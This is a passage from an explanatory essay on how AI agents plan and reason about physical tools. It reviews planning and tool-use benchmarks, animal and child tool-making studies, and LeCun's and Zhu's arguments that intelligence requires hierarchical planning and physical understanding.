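Liu and colleagues then replaced some of the necessary tools with faulty or misleading ones. Some of these returned an error message. Others returned useless information without an error, so a tool for checking a refund might report the status as "tuna". Others did a similar but different job. At least one route to the answer always remained, but GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 51.90% to about 30% when there was only one, and to 11.36% when that one was the longest of the original routes.

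Tool failures did the most harm when the tool returned a useless answer without an error message, and agents often used such answers as inputs to other tools. Telling an agent to try again after a wrong answer, up to five times, usually raised its score by less than five points.

Most failures began after the agent had made some progress. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failed runs without blocked tools, the agent made a useful call, then one that didn't help, and never made progress again. In the failed runs that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent made 78.0% of its unproductive calls after it had already found a useful tool. Agents tended to choose from the tools they had found most recently, even when an older one would have been more useful.

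A program could do much of this work. Liu and colleagues' code finds every valid route by treating the tools as links between kinds of information. An agent with a terminal could record each tool it finds and run a similar search. The agents in this test could only look for tools, call them or answer. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would plan if it could write such a program.

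### Types of planning error

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, looked for errors in plans before agents carried them out. They used 4,209 test cases and sorted the errors into six types:

- misunderstanding the goal
- stopping too early or leaving out part of the task
- breaking a constraint or instruction
- making a logical error, such as leaving out a step that a later one depends on
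- misunderstanding what a tool does
- inventing facts or results

In some cases, the model had to write the whole plan at once. In others, it saw what had happened so far and chose the next one to three actions. The researchers also repeated some cases with two to ten irrelevant tools added. The scores below are percentages of correct plans. The first two columns come from the full sets of cases, and the last two from the smaller set used to test extra tools.

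| Model | Whole plan | Next actions | Whole plan, original tools | Whole plan, extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 55.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3 | 80.1 | 77.2 | 69.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1 | 77.3 | 79.3 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | 19.5 | 57.6 | 26.7 | 21.4 |

Every model did better when it chose only the next few actions than when it planned the whole task, and Sun and colleagues found the same result on 300 matched cases. GPT-5's most common error in whole plans was breaking a constraint, which happened in 16.4% of cases. When it chose only the next actions, logical errors were the most common, at 16.3%. Extra tools had little effect on choosing the next actions but reduced GPT-5's accuracy on whole plans by 22 points. A whole plan requires many tool choices, and one bad choice can make the rest of the plan fail.

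When a tool broke and a substitute was available, Gemini 3 Pro switched to the substitute in 78.0% of cases, compared with 42.3% for GPT-4o. Models were less reliable at recognizing that a task was impossible. GPT-5 refused 80% of tasks with contradictory requirements but only 40% of those with missing information. When Sun and colleagues removed a tool that the task required, GPT-5 refused 75% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16%. Refusing is correct in this test because the agent has a fixed set of tools, but an agent with a terminal might do better to make the missing tool.

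Correcting the errors in a plan can improve an agent's results. In tests with simulated customers, GPT-4o earned an average reward of 0.54 without a plan, 0.56 when it wrote one first, and 0.63 when it revised the plan after criticism. Two other models also improved. But the critic was Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o. It also seems to have had reference information that the agent couldn't see, although it was instructed not to reveal any. So the improvement doesn't show how well GPT-4o could correct its own plan without that help.

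The newest models in this study date from 2025, and another language model judged the plans. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing types of error than for estimating how often current agents make them.

### Whether agents follow the plans they declare

An agent may write a sound plan and then do something else. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, asked agents to choose one of four planning modes:

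- *predefined*, in which the agent writes a complete plan and follows it without changes
- *sequential*, in which it revises the rest of the plan after each step
- *hierarchical*, in which one part of the system divides the task into subgoals and gives them to other parts
- *search*, in which the agent makes several plans, carries out each one, and a judge picks the best result

In the first setup, agents had the plan in their context and acted one step at a time as usual. A run counted as following the plan if the agent completed every step in the declared order, even if it took other actions in between. The share of runs that followed the plan ranged from 12.1%, for Gemma-4-26B on software repairs, to 67.9%, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on WebArena, a set of website tasks. On three of the four benchmarks, agents followed fewer than half of their plans with every model tested, and usually fewer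 than a quarter of their hierarchical plans.

Agents followed long plans less often than short ones, which would happen even if their chance of following each step stayed the same. With an 85% chance per step, an agent would follow a five-step plan 44% of the time and a ten-step plan 20% of the time. On ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks, DeepSeek followed 36.7% of plans with four or five steps and 21.4% of those with six or seven, roughly the drop expected from a constant chance per step. Gemma's rate fell much more steeply, from 49.6% to 4.8%.

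Judging whether an agent has followed a plan is also hard. When two people checked 100 runs, their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with the automatic checker was about the same. Leaving a plan is not always a mistake, because the agent may have learned something that makes the plan a worse choice.

Oota and colleagues then built the planning modes into the harness, so the agent had to follow the chosen structure. The table shows the percentage of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed.

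| Method | ALFWorld | Software repairs | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, no plan | 44.0 | 38.4 | 45.5 |
| Plan in the context only | 48.0 | 36.0 | 47.2 |
| Predefined | 55.6 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Sequential | 63.3 | 39.5 | 38.9 |
| Hierarchical | 84.0 | 44.2 | 53.7 |
| Search | 91.8 | 40.0 | 58.0 |

The plan made little difference when it was only in the context, but enforcing a hierarchical structure raised success on all three benchmarks. The best mode varied because some tasks need exploration, while others divide naturally into parts. Search may suit ALFWorld because an agent often doesn't know where an object is, and hierarchy may suit software repairs because finding a fault, changing the code and testing it are fairly separate jobs. The best mode also depended on the model. With Gemma, hierarchy did better than search on ALFWorld and WebArena.

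Search also benefits from making several attempts. When Oota and colleagues gave the ordinary step-by-step agent three attempts and the same judge, search still did better on ALFWorld and WebArena, but by a smaller margin. A search agent carries out each plan and observes the result instead of predicting it. This works in a game the agent can restart, but not when shopping for an iPad, where each trial would place a real order.

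The researchers also tested whether choosing a different mode for each task would help, and found little evidence that individual tasks needed different modes. At least one of DeepSeek's four modes worked for 55.2% of the software repairs, compared with 44.2% for hierarchy alone, but using four modes also means making four attempts. Repeating the best single mode closed almost all of the gap on the three benchmarks where they tested this. The models' own choices of mode were no better than random ones made in the same proportions.

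Judging a plan by reading it also did little to predict whether the agent would succeed. On ALFWorld, the correlation between a plan's quality score and success was never above 0.18. DeepSeek's highest-rated plans were sequential, but it completed far more tasks with search. These results are compatible with the gains that Sun and colleagues found from correcting plans, because fixing a specific error can help even when an overall score predicts little.

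### How detailed a plan should be

A plan can be too vague to help or so detailed that it soon becomes wrong. In *From Coarse to Fine*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose the level of detail for each task. Their system, AdaPlan-H, might begin a plan for putting a clean mug on a desk with "clean a mug and take it to the desk". A second level could list finding, washing and carrying the mug as separate steps, and a third could add where to look for it.

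The researchers created training examples by having GPT-4o write five plans for each task, each with three levels of detail. They then made shorter versions with only the first level or the first two. A small agent attempted the task several times with every version, and the planner learned from the version with the best average result, with a preference for fewer levels. Further training taught the planner to prefer the right number of levels and better plans.

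On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, an agent using Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 75.4% of the time without a plan. With plans from GPT-4o, which had no special training for writing them, its success rate fell to 54.5%. The rate was 82.8% with a trained planner that always wrote single-level plans, and 88.8% with AdaPlan-H. Even a plan from a stronger model can therefore lower an agent's success rate if it doesn't suit that agent.

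It is less clear that the improvement comes from adjusting the level of detail. With Llama 3.1 8B on the same tasks, AdaPlan-H reached 59.0%, while planners that always wrote one, two or three levels reached 23.9%, 38.1% and 50.8%. But in ScienceWorld, a game about science experiments, always writing three levels had a slightly higher average score than adjusting the number, with 56.0 against 55.3 on unfamiliar tasks and 62.6 against 58.8 on familiar ones. Tan and colleagues limited plans to three levels, so we don't know whether more would have helped.

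AdaPlan-H's levels are all descriptions of the same plan. The system compares the results of different plans during training, but for a new task it writes only one. Unlike H-JEPA, it doesn't predict and compare outcomes at each level. It has learned to write layered plans, which is useful, but this doesn't show that its planning process is hierarchical.

### What long tasks reveal about planning

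Agents can now finish some very long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, although a correction in March reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so it can't give precise time horizons for the strongest models.

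An agent that never plans in layers could still have a long time horizon if it is good at noticing and repairing mistakes. Suppose a task has 200 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If any mistake ruins the task, the agent succeeds 13% of the time. If it can repair nine out of ten mistakes, it succeeds 82% of the time, with no change in how it plans. Real tasks are less uniform, but a coding agent gets error messages and test results that let it repair many of its mistakes.

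ARC-AGI-3 penalizes careless trial and error in its games by lowering the score for extra moves. At its release in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. With a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

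These scores make it implausible that current agents only react to the latest screen. To score well, an agent has to learn unfamiliar rules and use them efficiently. But the score doesn't show how the agent did this. It could have used a flat search, followed a good policy once it knew the rules, or written a program to find the solution, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in some of Wang and colleagues' tests.

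The 37-point gap between the two harnesses also shows how much an agent's performance can depend on software outside the model. These harnesses differed in how they managed context, and the gap may have had nothing to do with planning. Other harnesses supply the layers of a plan directly. In the hierarchical mode that Oota and colleagues built, the model proposed the subgoals, but the software required it to divide the task and then worked through the parts in order. Such structures had the largest advantage over step-by-step action on longer tasks, where it is also easiest to mistake the harness's organisation for the model's.

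## Physical reasoning and the invention of physical tools

When an agent's program fails in a terminal, the agent can usually edit the text and run it again at almost no cost. A physical tool depends on weight, stiffness and friction, and a failed attempt can use up the material. Suppose a small bucket of food sits at the bottom of a narrow upright tube, and the only object within reach is a straight piece of wire. Getting the food out requires four things:

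- seeing which property is missing, in this case something at the end of the wire that will catch the bucket's handle
- predicting forces and contacts, such as whether a bend in the wire will hold the bucket's weight or open out
- choosing or shaping the material, which has to be soft enough to bend and stiff enough to lift
- correcting the tool after a failure, for instance by tightening the bend if the handle slips off

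Most tests of AI models cover only one or two of these. Researchers have given the whole bucket problem to crows and children, whose results are a useful comparison.

### The crow that bent a wire

In *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows*, Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik (2002) were testing whether two captive crows would choose a hooked wire over a straight one. On the fifth trial, the male took the hooked wire away. The female, Betty, bent the straight wire into a hook and used it to lift out a bucket of food.

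To find out whether she would do it again, the researchers put a straight 9 cm piece of garden wire on top of the tube in each trial. They left the birds alone until one of them got the food or dropped the wire out of reach. The birds dropped the wire in seven of the 17 trials. In the other ten, Betty bent the wire and got the food nine times, and the male got it once with the wire still straight. Betty nearly always tried the straight wire first, for about 15 seconds on average. She then wedged one end in sticky tape or held it in her feet, and pulled the other end sideways with her beak.

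How much Betty the crow invented depends on what she already knew. She had used ready-made wire hooks but had never seen anyone make one, and her only experience of bendable material was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier. Weir and colleagues therefore thought it unlikely that she had learned the technique by chance.

Later fieldwork made this less certain. In *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016) watched 18 wild-caught crows make 85 hooked tools from sticks. Ten of the birds also bent the shaft, and one did so by wedging the stick in a hole and pulling it sideways, much as Betty had. Betty was caught in the wild as a young bird, so she may have been applying a habit of her species to a new material. Rutz and colleagues don't rule out that she understood the problem. They suggest Betty's experiment needed a control task in which bending the wire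 was unnecessary, since a crow acting from habit might have bent it anyway. They consider a similar experiment with rooks more convincing, because rooks aren't known to use foraging tools in the wild.

The same doubt applies to language models. If one suggests bending a coat hanger to fish keys out of a drain, it may only be repeating a household tip from its training data.

### Children can copy a hook long before they invent one

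Beck, Apperly and colleagues (2011) gave the problem to children in *Making tools isn't child's play*. *Individual differences in children's innovative problem-solving* describes a typical version. The child first bends pipe cleaners around a pen, to learn that they bend. The experimenter then shows the child a tall transparent tube with a bucket at the bottom. The bucket contains a sticker that the child can keep. The experimenter provides one straight pipe cleaner. If the child hasn't succeeded after a minute, the experimenter shows the child how to make a hook and lets them try again.

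When Beck and colleagues offered children aged four to seven a ready-made hook, the children chose it, but three- to five-year-olds consistently failed to make one themselves. After a demonstration, even the youngest found it easy. In one group of 51 children, 2 of the 24 four- and five-year-olds and 8 of the 27 six- and seven-year-olds made a hook unaided, and nearly all the others succeeded after a demonstration. Beck and colleagues found that eight-year-olds performed at a mature level, but *Involvement of Technical Reasoning More Than Functional Knowledge* reports that about half of eight-year-olds succeed and that children keep improving until the age of 16 or 17.

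Children who grow up with fewer manufactured goods have the same difficulty. *Is tool-making knowledge robust over time and across problems?* reports that children under eight rarely make the hook in either British or Bushman communities, although Bushman children make more of their own playthings. *Why do children lack the flexibility to innovate tools?* (Cutting, Apperly and Beck, 2011) reports little sign that children fail because they think they aren't allowed to bend the pipe cleaner, or because they can't give up a method that worked before.

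A better explanation is that the child has to think of the hook and then work out how to bend a straight wire into one. In *The puzzling difficulty of tool innovation* (2014), older children struggled to think of the parts of the solution but could combine them, while younger children couldn't combine them even when told what they were.

Betty had an advantage over these children because she had already used hooks on the same apparatus. In 2017, Whalley, Cutting and Beck let children use a ready-made hook first, and these children were significantly more likely to make one later. According to the University of Birmingham's *Paper explores children's tool innovation*, children aged four to seven with this experience did at least as well as the birds.

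These experiments separate choosing a suitable tool, copying one and inventing one. Asking a model which of several objects would work tests the ability to choose a tool, as does offering a four-year-old a ready-made hook.

### Choosing a tool from a picture

In an early comparison of children and language models, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) asked children, adults and several models to choose an object for a job when the usual tool was missing. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, they could choose a ruler, which normally goes with a compass, or a teapot, which has a round base to trace. Children and adults mostly chose the useful object. Most of the models did worse, although they were good at identifying which objects normally go together. Those models are now several generations old, and they read descriptions of the objects instead of seeing them.

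*PhysToolBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models that accept images. Each of about 1,000 questions shows a picture of numbered objects and describes a task. The model must give the numbers of the objects it would use, or answer "None". Five people also took the test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| What the question requires | GPT-5 | o3 | Worst and best person |
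|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing an ordinary tool, such as a knife for vegetables | 90.2 | 93.0 | 91.7–96.2 |
| Choosing by a property, such as a pan that withstands high heat | 63.8 | 67.0 | 87.8–93.6 |
| Combining objects, such as batteries and a remote control | 50.4 | 46.8 | 85.1–90.8 |
| Noticing that the right tool is broken, such as a cracked plunger | 36.8 | 22.9 | 90.4–94.0 |
| Finding a substitute, such as a coin to turn a screw | 46.0 | 49.5 | 81.7–89.1 |

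The models recognized ordinary tools about as well as people did and were much worse at everything else. Zhang and colleagues call the last level "tool creation", but the model only has to pick out objects by number. It doesn't have to shape anything, predict how much force a coin can transmit or try again when the coin slips.

Some of the errors occurred because the models missed details in the picture. When Zhang and colleagues added a program that cropped each object out of the picture for a second look, GPT-5's score on broken tools rose from 36.8% to 54.8%. However, a score at that level may not show that a model can recognize broken tools, since Prismatic-7B, a small model, got 56.0% by answering "None" to almost everything.

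Four models in the study, including Prismatic-7B, serve as the basis for vision-language-action systems, which turn camera images and instructions directly into robot movements. These four scored between 4.6% and 15.9% overall, compared with 62.2% for GPT-5, which was among the models that understood tools best.

In June 2026, *Beyond APIs* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test with almost the same name, PhysTool-Bench. It has 2,510 scenes, such as workshops and kitchens, with an average of 8.6 tools each. Given an instruction, such as to bond the pieces of a broken ceramic, a model must list every tool the job needs and no others, in a workable order. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 13 models, with 21.0% of its lists fully correct, and GPT-5.2 got 10.7%. Gemini's score fell from 34.5% on jobs that needed two tools to 0.5% on jobs that needed six or more. Between 42% and 61%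 of the models' errors came from choosing a visible tool with a similar function instead of the right one.

The low scores partly reflect strict marking. A human tester scored only 38% overall and 75% on very familiar jobs, so many answers must depend on specialist knowledge or be open to dispute. Gemini models helped write the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro revised the answer key, which may have favoured that model.

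Ma and colleagues conclude that models see the tools well enough but lack common sense about what the tools are for. However, a specialised object-detection program found 13.4 percentage points more of the tools than the best model did, which suggests that the models also overlook things in the picture.

None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol's result on Plan-Bench is more recent, but that benchmark isn't mainly about tools.

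### Knowing why an object would work

An agent that chooses a coin to turn a screw may know only that people sometimes use coins for this. To adapt the idea to an unusual screw, it needs to know that the coin works because its edge is thin enough to fit the slot and stiff enough to turn the screw. Researchers use the term "affordance" for something an object's properties allow a user to do, such as turning a screw with a coin.

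*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha et al., 2026) tests whether models know which part of an object makes a particular use possible. It has 14,000 written tasks, generated from a database of about 4,000 objects and their parts, physical properties and possible uses. In one example, a key can open a sealed box because its tip is rigid and sharp. Ten models often named a plausible object, but their scores dropped by more than 60% when they also had to identify the right part or property. Models in the GPT-5 family, which do well on logical reasoning, were worse at finding new uses than Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model.

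A language model helped create the database, and each task has an intended solution. So a model that suggested prying the box open with some other part could lose marks for an answer that would work. This may exaggerate the drop, but it doesn't obviously explain why the GPT-5 models did worse than Qwen3-32B.

Telling a model how to think about the problem helped only slightly. In a preliminary test on 100 tasks, Qian and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 mini to list the available objects, divide them into parts and work out each part's properties before answering. Another model rated the answers from 1 to 5. The average rating for physical accuracy rose from 3.44 to 3.54, but the answers became less creative. The instructions resemble telling children the parts of the hook solution, which didn't help the younger ones.

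Predicting forces also requires quantities. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TriPhysBench*, wrote 410 questions about 200 videos of real events, from bicycle repairs to rolling marbles. A model might have to estimate the kinetic energy of a mechanic's hand. It must measure the speed *v* of the wrist from the video, look up a typical mass *m* for a hand, and calculate

*E* = ½*mv*²

For a 0.4 kg hand moving at 3 metres per second, this gives 1.8 joules. Because the formula squares the speed, if the model overestimates the speed by 20%, its answer will be 44% too high, even if its physics is correct.

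Gemini 3.6 Flash did best of six models, answering 50.38% of questions correctly. Sun and colleagues then trained the open model Qwen3.6-27B on complete worked solutions that included searches and calculations. On 110 questions about videos it had not seen, the trained model scored 58.18%, compared with 51.14% for GPT-5.5. Training can therefore reduce the weakness. Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer key, because Sun and colleagues used language models to write and check the reference answers.

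These results show that models often identify useful objects and can do a good deal of quantitative physics, which makes it hard to accept LeCun's description of current systems as "completely helpless" in the physical world. But models are unreliable at predicting how an object will behave from how it looks, and a toolmaker depends on that ability.

### Predicting contact with a learned model

An agent could try out a tool in a world model before making it. Many recent world models generate video, so an agent could in principle ask for a clip of a bent wire lifting a bucket. In *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey of 200 papers published up to June 2026, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) list the faults that such clips still contain. Objects appear or vanish without cause, shapes drift, collisions look physically wrong, and the same action can have different results at different times.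 They attribute these faults to the systems learning what usually happens next in videos rather than calculating how forces act on objects.

Collisions and contacts matter especially for tools, because a hook works only where it touches the handle. A realistic video also leaves out information that a toolmaker needs. It could show the bucket rising but not the force on the hook's bend, so the agent wouldn't know how close the hook was to straightening. Of 163 systems that Wang and colleagues examined, only 6 let another program query the state of individual objects or physical quantities during the simulation.

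An agent with a terminal can run a conventional physics simulator, which calculates these quantities from equations, so the agent doesn't have to predict every contact itself. It still has to describe the situation correctly to the simulator, including the shapes, weights and friction, which someone has to measure in the real world.

### Reproducing a shape in computer-aided design

Computer-aided design lies between writing software and making a physical tool. The agent writes a program, but the program describes a solid object that a machine could manufacture. BenchCAD, a benchmark of 17,900 such objects, shows the model four views of a solid and asks for a program that reproduces it. The score is the overlap between the two shapes:

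overlap = volume that both shapes occupy / volume that either shape occupies

If the target and the copy each have a volume of 100 cm³ and share 88 cm³, together they occupy 112 cm³ and the overlap is about 79%. A program that doesn't run scores zero.

Lu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on 212 of these objects in CUAWright, the terminal harness, where the agent could draw its attempt, measure it against the views and correct it. It reached an average overlap of 79.0%, and did almost as well on the hard objects (76.9%) as on the easy ones (78.6%). OpenAI had reported 55.8% for the same model with the benchmark's own tools. OpenAI used a different, unspecified selection of objects, but the two selections were probably about equally difficult, because the model scored nearly the same on both without tools (43.8% and 44.4%). Looking at a first attempt and correcting it evidently helps a great deal.

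In CADGenBench, the agent must produce a valid and accurate model of a mechanical part from a description. GPT-5.6 Sol in CUAWright scored 55.7% overall on 81 parts. It did better at changing an existing design (66.0%) than at creating a new one (49.0%).

An agent could do very well on BenchCAD without being able to invent a tool, because it is given the shape to reproduce. The overlap score also doesn't account for the object's purpose. Suppose the target is a hook like Betty's, made from 90 mm of thin wire with the last 15 mm bent to one side. A straight wire of the same length shares 75 mm with it. Ignoring the small overlap at the corner, the two wires together occupy 105 mm, so the straight wire scores 75/105, or 71%, although it can't catch the bucket's handle. A hook bent to the opposite side would lift the bucket but also scores 71%, so the score doesn't distinguish a useless object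 from a good alternative. Similarly, H-JEPA's planned movements could closely match a human operator's and still miss the block.

To test invention, a benchmark would have to state a purpose, let the agent choose the tool's shape, and check whether the tool serves that purpose. Some robotics researchers have built similar systems.

### Designing tools for a robot

RoboTool, from 2023, used several language-model components to turn a written problem into code for a robot. The robot used nearby objects in unusual ways, for instance to reach something beyond its grasp. The researchers tested it in only six scenarios, using a robot arm and a four-legged robot, both in simulation and on real hardware. Ma and colleagues point out that systems like this often start from a prepared description of the scene, so the robot doesn't have to recognize a possible tool by sight. People also supplied the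 objects, and most of the problems could be solved by choosing and arranging them.

In *VLMgineer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model designs tools and plans how to use them. The model receives a picture of a simulated scene, the program that runs the simulation and a description of the task. It then writes several tool designs and several plans for using each one. Each design is a text file describing simple shapes joined together, and the simulator attaches the finished tool to the end of a robot arm. Each plan is a list of positions for the arm to move through, with six numbers per position for location and angle and one for opening or closing the gripper.

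The simulator runs each combination of tool and plan and scores it from 0 to 1. The harness shows the highest-scoring ones to the model and prompts it for new versions, which either change one feature of a design or combine features from two. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds. In a task where the robot had to gather loose balls, the first scoop was open at the top and the balls bounced out. Later versions had guards that kept them in.

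Gao and colleagues tested the system on 12 tasks that are difficult or impossible with an ordinary gripper. One task, dislodging a cube from a confined space, was inspired by how New Caledonian crows use tools. The system's designs scored an average of 24.3% higher than existing tools on the four tasks where such tools were available, and 64.7% higher than designs the model produced from people's written instructions.

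Neither comparison shows that the model is a better toolmaker than a person. The existing tools, which included a spatula and a hockey stick, weren't designed for a robot doing these tasks. Three people wrote the instructions, with five minutes per task to describe a tool and how to use it. The model then produced five versions of each tool with ten plans for each version, and the researchers kept the best. Nobody could revise a design after seeing it fail, whereas VLMgineer revised its designs repeatedly. VLMgineer's own scores fell when Gao and colleagues removed the later rounds of revision. A fairer comparison would let people watch the simulation and make the same number of revisions.

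The system still does much more than choose from a picture. The model decided which shape would help, and the designs improved in response to failure. But the simulator predicted the forces and contacts, and the model had little choice of material because the design format allows only simple shapes with few material properties. People supplied the tasks, the simulation program, the instruction to design a tool and a scoring rule for each task that gave credit for partial progress. Betty received no such credit and had one piece of wire per trial.

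In the July 2025 version, all of VLMgineer's tests were in simulation. A manufactured copy of the ball scoop might bend under the weight, or let the balls roll out because the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one. The robot would need to find out which had happened before it could improve the design, and each new attempt would require making another scoop from plastic or metal.

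## Does intelligence require hierarchical planning and physical reasoning?

A robot that can't work out why its scoop failed is a poor toolmaker, but that doesn't settle whether it also lacks intelligence. Some researchers argue that it does, and their argument is worth considering in its strongest form.

### LeCun's trip to Paris and Zhu's two birds

In his 2022 position paper, LeCun asked how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals, and how they could plan at several levels of abstraction. He illustrated the second question in his lecture slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), with a trip from his office in New York to Paris. Its subgoals range from getting to the airport down to going out to the street to find a taxi. Nobody could plan the whole trip in advance as a series of muscle movements, because details such as where the taxi will stop are unknown at the start.

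LeCun's case for physical understanding starts from what children can do. Any ten-year-old can learn to clear a dinner table in minutes, and any 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but robots can do neither. He puts this down to experience. By his estimate, a large language model of the time learned from about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with some 20 million bytes a second arriving through the optic nerves:

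16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes

That is about 50 times what the model received. LeCun concludes that most human and animal knowledge has nothing to do with language.

On this view, improvising a tool is one use of a general ability to predict. VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun’s vision for creating autonomous machines* gives the example of an agent that needs to drive in a nail. The agent would look for something heavy and solid, plan how to pick it up and swing it, and judge whether something better was within reach.

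LeCun acknowledged to Wired that language models are "becoming really good at generating code" and will be useful in many applications, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that they do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, whereas most information about the real world is much harder to predict, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He objects that almost no agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and he told an audience at Brown University that acting without such predictions is "a very bad way to produce an action". His company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build systems around world models, so he and the companies that sell language models have opposing financial interests in this debate.

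Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who leads a research institute in Beijing, made a similar case in his 2017 essay *浅谈人工智能* ("A Brief Discussion of Artificial Intelligence"). He compared the chatbots of the time to parrots, which can repeat a sentence without connecting it to anything in the world, and contrasted them with a wild crow in Japan that had a nut it couldn't crack. The crow let passing cars crush the nut, then moved to a pedestrian crossing, where it could collect the pieces while the traffic was stopped. In Zhu's view, the parrot needs a lot of data for a small task, while the crow, which nobody had trained, does a large task with very little. Ma, Zhang and Zhu made a related argument about large language models in *Brain in a Vat* (2023).

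Put together, these views amount to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence requires hierarchical planning.
2. Intelligence requires a grasp of the physical world.
3. Models that learn by predicting text cannot acquire either.
4. Therefore, more training of this kind will not produce intelligence.

### A definition or a prediction

The first two premises can be read in two ways. Someone might define "intelligence" to include layered planning and physical understanding. The premises are then true by definition, but they can't be used to predict what a language model will be able to do next year. A model could run a company's accounts and prove new theorems and still not be intelligent in this sense.

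The premises can be read as predictions that a system without these abilities will fail at certain tasks. These predictions can be tested, and some have been wrong. In his 2024 slides, LeCun listed things that language models are not good for, including reasoning, planning, mathematics and using tools such as search engines and calculators. But in Seoul he counted mathematics among their strengths, and agents now routinely use search engines. Other predictions have held up better. In October 2026 he could still point out that no robot does a job without being trained for it, and that no car drives itself everywhere a person can.

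A defender could say that the models have changed. The slides said the problem was not fixable "without a major redesign", and developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before they answer. If that counts as a redesign, the 2024 argument no longer applies to current models. LeCun seems to think it still does. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated in September 2025 that autoregressive models, which produce text one token at a time, are "doomed".

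### Three test cases

Someone paralysed from birth who communicates by moving their eyes can plainly be intelligent, so intelligence doesn't require skill in handling objects. LeCun has a good reply, that this person has spent years watching how objects behave. LeCun's premise is about understanding the physical world, and moving things around is only one way to learn about it. But this reply weakens his evidence from robots, because a robot that can't clear a table may lack understanding, or it may have poor grippers, slow control or too few sensors in its fingertips.

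An excellent mathematician may drop cups and be unable to put up a shelf, so mathematical ability evidently doesn't require physical skill. A critic can still argue that intelligence requires more basic physical knowledge, since the mathematician knows that a dropped cup falls and that a shelf with one bracket will tip. But it is hard to decide how much of this knowledge is enough. Current models also know that dropped cups fall, and they can do a fair amount of quantitative physics, although they often misjudge how an object will behave from how it looks. They would meet a low standard, and a standard high enough to exclude them, such as being able to tell which bracket will hold, might exclude the mathematician too.

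The critic's best answer is probably that the mathematician's modest knowledge is dependable, unlike the model's. That seems right at present, but this answer turns a requirement for intelligence into a matter of reliability, which can improve with training.

The third case is an animal that plans little. A pigeon can learn by trial and error to sort photographs into categories, without any sign that it looks ahead. Most people would grant it some intelligence, so planning can't be necessary for every kind of intelligence. LeCun usually makes the narrower claim that language models won't reach *human-level* intelligence, and the first premise is much more plausible for intelligence of that kind. It is hard to imagine anyone building a bridge or running a hospital without making the large decisions before the small ones.

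Zhu's crow is an awkward example for the first premise. The crow may have dropped a nut on a road by chance, found it crushed, and gradually started using crossings because they were safer. It could have learned each stage by trial and error, with no plan connecting them. As with Betty's hook, we can't tell from the result alone whether the bird planned. If the crow did learn by trial and error, either it is less intelligent than Zhu supposes, or an animal can solve an impressive physical problem without planning.

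LeCun's own proposal also weakens the case for treating planning as a strict requirement, because it lets an agent turn the results of planning into a policy and later act well without planning. An agent with a broad enough set of these policies would seldom need to plan in familiar situations. The first premise is therefore strongest for unfamiliar situations, where none of the agent's policies apply.

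### What text can teach

LeCun's comparison of bytes, the simplest support for the third premise, is weaker than it looks. Most of what reaches a child's eyes in one second is nearly the same as in the second before, whereas a page on levers condenses what many people learned over centuries. People blind from birth receive nothing useful through their optic nerves, yet they still learn that cups fall and shelves tip. They learn this partly by touch, so their case supports LeCun's broader view that the senses matter, but it also shows that the number of bytes isn't what matters.

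The phrase "models that learn by predicting text" also describes fewer and fewer systems. Many current models also learn from images and from practice at solving problems. LeCun's more serious objection applies to these models too. He argues that a system that tries to predict every detail of an image will fail because most details are unpredictable, and that it should predict an abstract description instead. The objects that vanish and change shape in generated video are some evidence for this. But his argument is about which method learns physics best, and it doesn't show that other methods can't learn it.

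LeCun also argues that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't do more computation for a harder question. This is true of a single token, but a model can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps on a simple task of adding up numbers from a list. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, couldn't complete even four steps in one turn. DeepSeek-R1, a version that reasons before it answers, completed more than 100.

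### The compounding-error argument

LeCun's best-known argument for the third premise is mathematical. Let *e* be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If nothing can bring it back, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

*P* = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

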